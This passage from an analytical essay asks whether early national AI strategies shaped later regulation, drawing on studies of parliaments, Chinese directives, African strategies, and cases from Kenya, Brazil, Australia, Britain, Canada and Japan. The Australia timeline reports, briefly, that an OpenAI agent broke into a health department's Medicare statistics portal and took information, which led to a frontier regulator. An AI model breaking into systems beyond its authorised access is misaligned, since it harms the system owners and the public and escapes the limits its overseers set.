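The subject of the debate and the coding categories probably explain more. Speakers are more likely to promise investment in a debate about jobs than in one about deepfakes or surveillance. Chueri and Törnberg also separate what speakers think AI will do from what they want done about it. Social democrats, for example, described AI as a threat to workers about as often as they described it as an opportunity, but on balance they still favoured promoting it. A coder would therefore put many of these speeches under risk if counting worries, but under growth if counting policy proposals.

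Among party families, the radical left most clearly favoured restricting AI, the Greens were evenly divided, and the radical right sided with conservatives and liberals in favour of adopting it. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to want more of it, even after controlling for party family, country and year.

This last result is a reason for caution when using parliamentary debates to judge governments. An alarmed speech may come from someone with no say over the budget, and a party may sound more optimistic because it has won an election. Governments write the strategies, which should lean towards growth for the same reason. Some of the difference between the findings on debates and the findings on strategies is therefore to be expected, even if nobody's views have changed.

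The figures also don't measure concern about frontier models. Speeches about AI and work were under 1% of all speeches even in 2026. "Regulation" here means measures such as limits on workplace surveillance, a say for employees, or taxes on robots. A legislator could oppose all of these and still want the state to test whether models can help people develop biological weapons.

### When a risk is a shortage of AI

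Studies of risk language are also hard to interpret because governments can describe having too little AI as a risk. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) examined EU policy documents and media articles from around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act, again combining automated analysis with reading. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the uneven regional distribution of computing resources, education and AI literacy, and large-scale harms.

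Cybersecurity overlaps with frontier risk, and harm at scale may too. But the risks of uneven computing resources and poor AI literacy are usually addressed by building data centres and training people, which have both been in growth plans since 2017. Some of the increased talk of risk is therefore talk of competitiveness in different words. Because the sources are mixed, it is also hard to tell how much of the emphasis came from officials and how much from journalists.

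Counting emotional words can mislead in the same way. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) read 22 European strategies and found that they combine fear with hope to create urgency. Some of the fear is about what AI might do, which is a reason for caution, but governments also warn about falling behind, which is a reason for speed. An automated count of anxious words would add the two together.

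Bucher and colleagues also observed three committees over six months as they drafted AI strategies, and concluded that the drafters chose this rhetoric deliberately, with the wider public as well as policymakers in mind. This is unusually direct evidence that people use frames as a resource. It also makes a strategy's wording weaker evidence of what its drafters believed. The researchers did not measure how readers reacted.

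### "Expansion" in Chinese directives

Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, tried to measure the direction of policy change in China. They paired paragraphs from earlier and later government documents and asked whether both govern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, expands, restricts or reverses it. Experts labelled 1,000 pairs from all areas of policy, and the researchers used these to train a language model, which then labelled pairs of AI-related directives from 1980 to 2024.

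| **Xi Jinping's era, 2013–2024** | **Pairs** | **Share of related pairs** |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 3,109 | 71% |
| Expansion | 1,147 | 26% |
| Restriction | 86 | 2% |
| Reversal | 18 | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | 60,951 | – |

Expansions outnumber restrictions by more than thirteen to one, but an expansion can tighten control of AI as well as promote it. The ratio therefore does not show that China has overwhelmingly promoted AI. An expansion is any broadening of a policy's coverage, resources, *obligations or stringency*, and a restriction is any narrowing or relaxation. A directive that gives AI laboratories more money is an expansion, and so is one that makes chatbot companies pass a harder security assessment. In the codebook's example of an expansion, the water ministry adds staffing standards to a programme for village water supply.

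This scheme counts deregulation as restriction. For example, Chinese regulators softened the draft accuracy rule for generative AI in 2023. Taken alone, that decision would count as a restriction, even though it gave companies more freedom.

Chang and colleagues conclude that China's path is "not the monotonic tightening often portrayed in Western media". The 86 restrictions suggest that policy did not move in only one direction. But the 1,147 expansions are not evidence against tightening, because an unknown number of them are themselves tightening. Separating promotion from control would require dividing the expansions into new support and new duties.

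The labels are also rough. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model matched the expert labels at 0.524, and two experts matched each other at 0.527. The model therefore did about as well as an expert, but the experts' limited agreement shows how hard the task is. In 20 cases, both experts thought that a later directive continued, expanded or restricted an earlier one, but they chose the same one of those three labels in only 7. Reversals are easier to label because officials usually state that they are repealing something.

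The total counts pairs of directives, not new policies, and one directive can appear in several pairs. About three-quarters of the expansions come from provincial documents. The differences between levels of government are more informative. National directives changed an earlier policy in 9.7% of pairs, ministerial ones in 7.6% and provincial ones in only 1.6%. This fits a system in which Beijing sets the direction and most provinces carry it out, and it supports looking mainly at central texts for changes in the frame. However, the era runs from 2013 to 2024, so its totals combine the 2017 plan, the response to ChatGPT and everything between them.

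### The disagreement that remains

Studies of parliaments disagree mostly because the researchers counted different things. Legislators talked far more about AI after 2022, and more of them raised ethics and regulation. They mostly still believed that policy could control the technology, and when they discussed jobs, they mostly wanted more AI. These findings are compatible with layering, in which new concerns are added to the economic framing, and fit poorly with the idea that alarm replaced it.

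It is still disputed whether European strategies have shifted away from economic opportunity. Chirita and Chirita report that they have, and no study with a different design has confirmed or refuted this. Faveri and Bhasin's study cannot settle it, because their method gives a theme a score of 1 whether it fills thirty pages or three.

None of these studies tracks frontier risk separately across the first-wave countries. *Safety* is too broad a category to isolate it, so *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) codes immediate and structural safety separately in African strategies. A better test would compare successive plans from the same government, such as Canada's of 2017 and 2026, and measure the share of text on growth, on everyday harms and on severe harm from frontier models. It would still miss the compute thresholds in South Korean and EU law, which take up a few lines but impose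 more on developers than many whole strategies do.

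## Did the early framing cause the later choices?

Canada's government put growth first in 2017 and again in 2026, which shows that the economic framing lasted but not why. The government may have been keeping to its earlier choice, or it may have had the same reasons to favor growth each time. We can't tell which from Canada alone. It would help to know what countries that wrote their first strategies later put first, and what governments with early strategies did when conditions changed.

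In AI policy, the new shops are the countries that wrote their first strategy after 2019, and especially those that wrote it after ChatGPT.

| If the main cause was | Latecomers should | First-wave governments should |
|---|---|---|
| **Early framing** | Regulate frontier models more readily | Regulate them less, the more narrowly economic their first strategy was |
| **A common interest in growth** | Put growth first too | Put growth first whatever they wrote in 2018 |
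| **Copying** | Reuse the first wave's aims and the EU's legal categories | Change course soon after a country they watch |
| **What the models can do** | Act when a new danger appears | Act at about the same time |

Copying between countries makes the test less reliable. If Kenyan ministers write about growth, they may simply want growth, or they may have borrowed the language from the first wave of strategies. If they borrowed it, the early framing did have an effect, but in another country.

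### The case for framing as a cause

Several scholars think narratives drive AI law. Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, make this case for the United States, China and the EU, and blame their divergent narratives for weak international agreements. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, argues that policymakers' beliefs about what AI *is* determine what the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* describes earlier cases in internet policy where the choice of analogy affected the outcome, and lists 55 analogies people have used for AI.

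The first draft of the EU's AI Act supports Boine. The Commission treated AI as a product with an intended purpose, like a lift or a toy, so the draft largely did not cover general-purpose models. But that gap came from seeing AI as a product, not from seeing it as a source of growth. A minister can combine the growth frame with almost any view of what AI is, so the frame alone predicts little about what a law will contain.

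The American story of a race with China is a useful test because it stayed the same while policy changed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story to 2017, when China's AI plan alarmed American technology and defence circles. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Some of Trump's officials used it to argue that Chinese AI should run on American chips. The story cannot explain the choice between these policies, since officials used it to justify both.

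The framing also helped people argue for things they already wanted. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules.

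### Latecomers in Africa

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* provides the broadest evidence on countries that adopted AI strategies later. It covers the strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. Most of these governments published their first strategy after ChatGPT's release, when frontier risk was already in the news. The researchers read each document in full and rated how much weight it gave to development and to safety. All thirteen national strategies rated high on development, but their safety ratings varied widely.

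| Weight given to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| **High** | Morocco, Nigeria |
| **Medium to high** | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| **Medium** | South Africa |
| **Low** | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Governments that heard about the dangers of AI before they wrote a strategy still put development first, as they would if they shared an interest in growth. In 2026, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, “Our slumber worries me more than AI,” expressing the fear of falling behind.

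The ratings are rough, and a country's score depends on which documents one reads. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. The study also groups loss of control with dependence on foreign technology and the concentration of power as "structural" risks, and counts cybercrime as a near-term risk, so it doesn't measure frontier risk separately. The researchers did, however, find little sustained attention to the dangers of more capable systems.

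Their first explanation is that poor governments treat safety as a luxury, though they object that disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm. Their second is that once officials see AI as an opportunity, they see safety as an obstacle, and early choices about infrastructure and standards then become hard to reverse. This path-dependence argument can't be tested with documents from only a few years, though these countries may be at the start of such a path.

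### Kenya and Brazil

Kenya joined the network of AI safety institutes in 2024 without having an institute, and published its first national AI strategy in 2025. Its attempt at an AI law is a bill from a single senator, Karen Nyamu, that would create an AI commissioner, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). There is good evidence of copying, since The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that the bill was meant to align Kenya with global standards, including the EU's AI Act.

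In July 2026 the government opened its own draft AI policy for public comment (allAfrica (2026), *Kenya*). A Senate committee rejected Nyamu's bill in October over fears that its penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation (Ngugi (2026), *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). By December the committee was advising that a law should wait for the national policy (Whitehead (2026), *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). British ministers had used much the same argument about innovation in 2018, but Kenyan senators did not need a first-wave strategy to reach it.

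Brazil is harder to classify because its first strategy dates from 2021, after the first wave but before ChatGPT. In 2022 a Senate commission of legal experts drafted a law that sorted AI uses by risk, mostly before ChatGPT's release. In 2024 the government announced a R$23 billion plan for AI, and a few months later, in December, the Senate passed a version of the bill and sent it to the lower house. Brazil was not a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes. Its combination of growth spending and a proposed law looks more like the EU's approach than Kenya's.

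In *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, Wang (2025) compares Brazil with the United States, France and Singapore, and concludes that leaders invest more in the state's capacity to compete when they perceive sharper international rivalry. Perceived rivalry is a plausible common cause of the growth programmes. But Wang chose four countries that had all increased that capacity and looked for what they shared. To rule out other causes, the comparison would also need a country whose leaders perceived fierce rivalry but did little to increase that capacity.

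### Australia changes its mind

Australia adopted voluntary ethics principles in 2019 and published its first AI action plan in 2021. It has changed course several times since then, which makes it the most informative case among the countries that started late.

- **September 2024:** the industry minister, Ed Husic, consulted the public on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, as the Australian Government (2024) announced.
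- **May 2025:** Tim Ayres replaced Husic in a reshuffle, and the process “evaporated”, in the words of Henry Fraser of the Queensland University of Technology.
- **December 2025:** a National AI Plan relied on existing laws instead. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* puts the budget for a new safety institute at A$29.9 million.
- **July 2026:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory standards, mainly for copyright and for data centres' use of land, power and water.
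- **September 2026:** OpenAI told the government that one of its agents had broken into a health department website in June.
- **November 2026:** Albanese announced a regulator for frontier developers.

The new duties would go well beyond the 2024 guardrails. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls throughout development and report incidents rapidly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). In October, a parliamentary committee had asked for even more, including independent experts inside the companies, and early access to new models for security agencies as a condition of training in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)).

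Husic's guardrails had produced nothing after fifteen months, but the government announced a regulator about two months after learning of the breach. The breach did little damage. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the agent entered a public-facing portal for Medicare statistics and that the information it took has since become public. But Medicare, the public health insurance system, is a source of national pride, and Albanese had opened his July speech by praising it (Albanese, *AI in Australia's interests*, 2026).

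Even so, the government continued to frame AI as a source of growth. In July Albanese had warned that legislating for every risk could mean “Australia missing out on investment altogether”, and in November he still called AI a generational opportunity. So far the government has only promised the regulator, and it has already abandoned one plan for binding rules.

The EU and South Korea were both in the first wave and have legal duties covering frontier models, but Australia, which was not in the first wave, has none. If the early strategies had made later regulation harder, Australia should have found it easier than the first wave to regulate these models. Wealth and administrative capacity may distort the wider comparison between first-wave and other countries, since rich states tend to write both strategies and laws early. Wealth can't explain Australia's lack of such duties, though, because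 Australia is also rich.

### Early aims and later laws

The early strategies of first-wave governments are poor predictors of their later laws. India had the most socially minded strategy and has no duties on frontier developers. French leaders spoke at length about public values in 2018, then opposed the EU's duties on such developers in 2023. South Korea mainly wanted to catch up with the United States and China, and it now has a statute covering very large models.

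Two cases fit the prediction better. In 2018, European Commission officials described a legal framework as a condition of competitiveness, and they later proposed one. In 2017, China's State Council promised both rules and social stability, and its regulators later wrote strict rules about political content. In both cases, an early view of the purpose of rules persisted. Every government shared the growth aim, so it can't account for the difference.

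### Britain, Canada and Japan compared

Britain, Canada and Japan allow a closer comparison. All three are rich parliamentary democracies that rely mostly on American models, and all three began with economic aims. Canada wanted to keep its researchers, Japan wanted its industries to use AI, and Britain wanted to be a global centre for it.

| | **Britain** | **Canada** | **Japan** |
|---|---|---|---|
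| **General AI law** | No bill | Bill of 2022, dead by January 2025 | Passed in May 2025, without penalties |
| **Safety institute** | Large, tests frontier models | Small, mostly research | Small, mostly guidance until 2026 |
| **Plan at the end of 2026** | Seek an international agreement first | Consumer protection, a larger institute | Duties on frontier developers, with penalties |

The early frame was not sufficient to produce any one of these routes, because the other two countries shared it and went elsewhere.

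The early economic framing may have made enforceable laws on frontier risk less likely, but it did not rule them out. South Korea also began with an economic strategy, and it has an enforceable duty. A defender of path dependence could argue that the three countries compared here shared a framing and that none of them had such a law in December 2026. The framing might explain that shared outcome, but the comparison depends heavily on describing the outcome only as the lack of an enforceable duty.

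Local events seem to explain more about the three routes. Britain's laboratory exists in large part because Rishi Sunak took an interest in the subject in 2023 and a taskforce already had £100 million. Canada's bill came from a minority government that had consulted few people. Lacking a majority can't be the whole explanation, because Japan's ruling coalition lost its lower-house majority in October 2024 and still passed the AI Promotion Act seven months later. Part of the difference may be how much each government asked of companies, since Japan's law had no penalties and so gave opponents less to oppose.

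### Ministries, institutes and companies

If path dependence shaped the later choices, the evidence should be in the ministries, institutes and companies that the first strategies put in charge or funded.

The early framing may have shaped later choices through the ministries put in charge of AI. In South Korea and Canada, the government chose the department that was promoting AI to regulate it too. But Australia's industry department is responsible for the country's safety institute, according to a departmental statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, and no first-wave strategy put it there. Governments often give AI to the ministry that looks after industry, and they can also move it elsewhere. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI in his own department, “effective today”, which doesn't suggest that the old arrangement was hard to leave.

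The public funding of research institutes is a better candidate for an early choice that shaped later ones. Canada's government funded the same three institutes through its growth programme in 2017, 2021 and 2026. That looks like path dependence in research funding, but there is little sign that it held back regulation. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, the Montréal institute, is one of the best-known advocates of regulation. In 2024 he urged members of Parliament to pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act quickly.

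Companies lobby governments whether or not a first strategy subsidised them. In May 2025, the month Ayres took over from Husic, the chair of the Tech Council of Australia met Ayres and his assistant minister. The council argued that existing regulation was sufficient. The Pearls and Irritations opinion article *Australia’s new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* describes the meeting but concedes that it does not prove what decided the matter.

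In Pierson's urn, the first draws matter most because each draw adds just one ball. AI budgets haven't grown in such even steps. Canada's 2026 strategy lists more than C$2 billion, at least sixteen times the C$125 million of 2017. When a later government can add that much at once, the early choices have much less influence.

### Rival causes

The abilities of the models best explain the timing of the 2026 measures. Between June and November, the American, Japanese, British and Australian governments all moved towards closer checks on frontier models, despite having different early strategies and different parties in power. All four now faced models that could break into computer networks with little help. This also explains why the new measures deal mostly with hacking and much less with biological weapons.

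The governments were reacting to the same few American models, but that doesn't explain the form their measures took. The White House chose a voluntary review, Albanese promised legal penalties, and Canadian ministers published a strategy with no duties on frontier developers. These cases also aren't independent, since the governments were watching one another as well as responding to the same models.

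American pressure probably matters most in Britain, where ministers fear losing access to models. It explains little before 2025, because Biden's government encouraged other countries to test AI. Canada's AI bill died months before June 2025, when Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks. That dispute gave Canadian ministers reason to be careful about regulating American firms, but it cannot explain the bill's failure. Australia, Japan and South Korea have all planned or passed legal duties that would cover American developers, even though they depend on the United States for their defence.

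Dependence on foreign technology is a wider version of the same cause. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) count only 32 countries with data centres built for AI, which leaves about 160 reliant on infrastructure abroad. They advise governments to secure access to the best models and spread their use. The paper comes from the Tony Blair Institute, which campaigns for rapid adoption, so the advice is not neutral. Still, shared dependence today would explain why first-wave countries and latecomers now write such similar plans, even if the framing of 2018 had no influence on them.

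Changes of government mattered a lot in the United States, where Trump could revoke Biden's order with a signature, but much less for Britain's institute. In Australia, the guardrails stalled after a change of minister within the same government. The industry lobbied the new minister, Ayres, in his first month, so nobody can tell from the timing whether the change of minister or the lobbying mattered more.

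Lobbying seems better at weakening or delaying rules than at stopping them for good. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a frontier AI bill because it would “let China take the lead on AI”. That bill failed, but a milder one became law a year later. The industry is divided, and OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory incident reporting. People worried about severe risks from AI have wealthy backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two research groups that appear to have shaped Biden's thinking on AI and China.

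### Too few countries

The later choices have six possible causes: early framing, changes of government, American pressure, lobbying, rivalry with China and the abilities of the AI models. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 64 ways, but there are only ten first-wave countries, and two of them share one AI law. Comparing so few cases cannot separate the six causes, especially since the early economic frame was present in every country.

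South Korea shows that a country with an economic strategy in the first wave could still impose duties on frontier developers. Kenyan senators put innovation first although their country had no first-wave strategy, so an early strategy was not necessary for that priority. The early framing may still have made duties on frontier developers somewhat less likely or slower to arrive. Internal documents would be better evidence of this than more countries, for instance a memo in which Canadian or Japanese officials rejected a duty because it would harm a programme begun in 2017. Most research on AI strategies relies on published texts, and officials seldom give such reasons in public.
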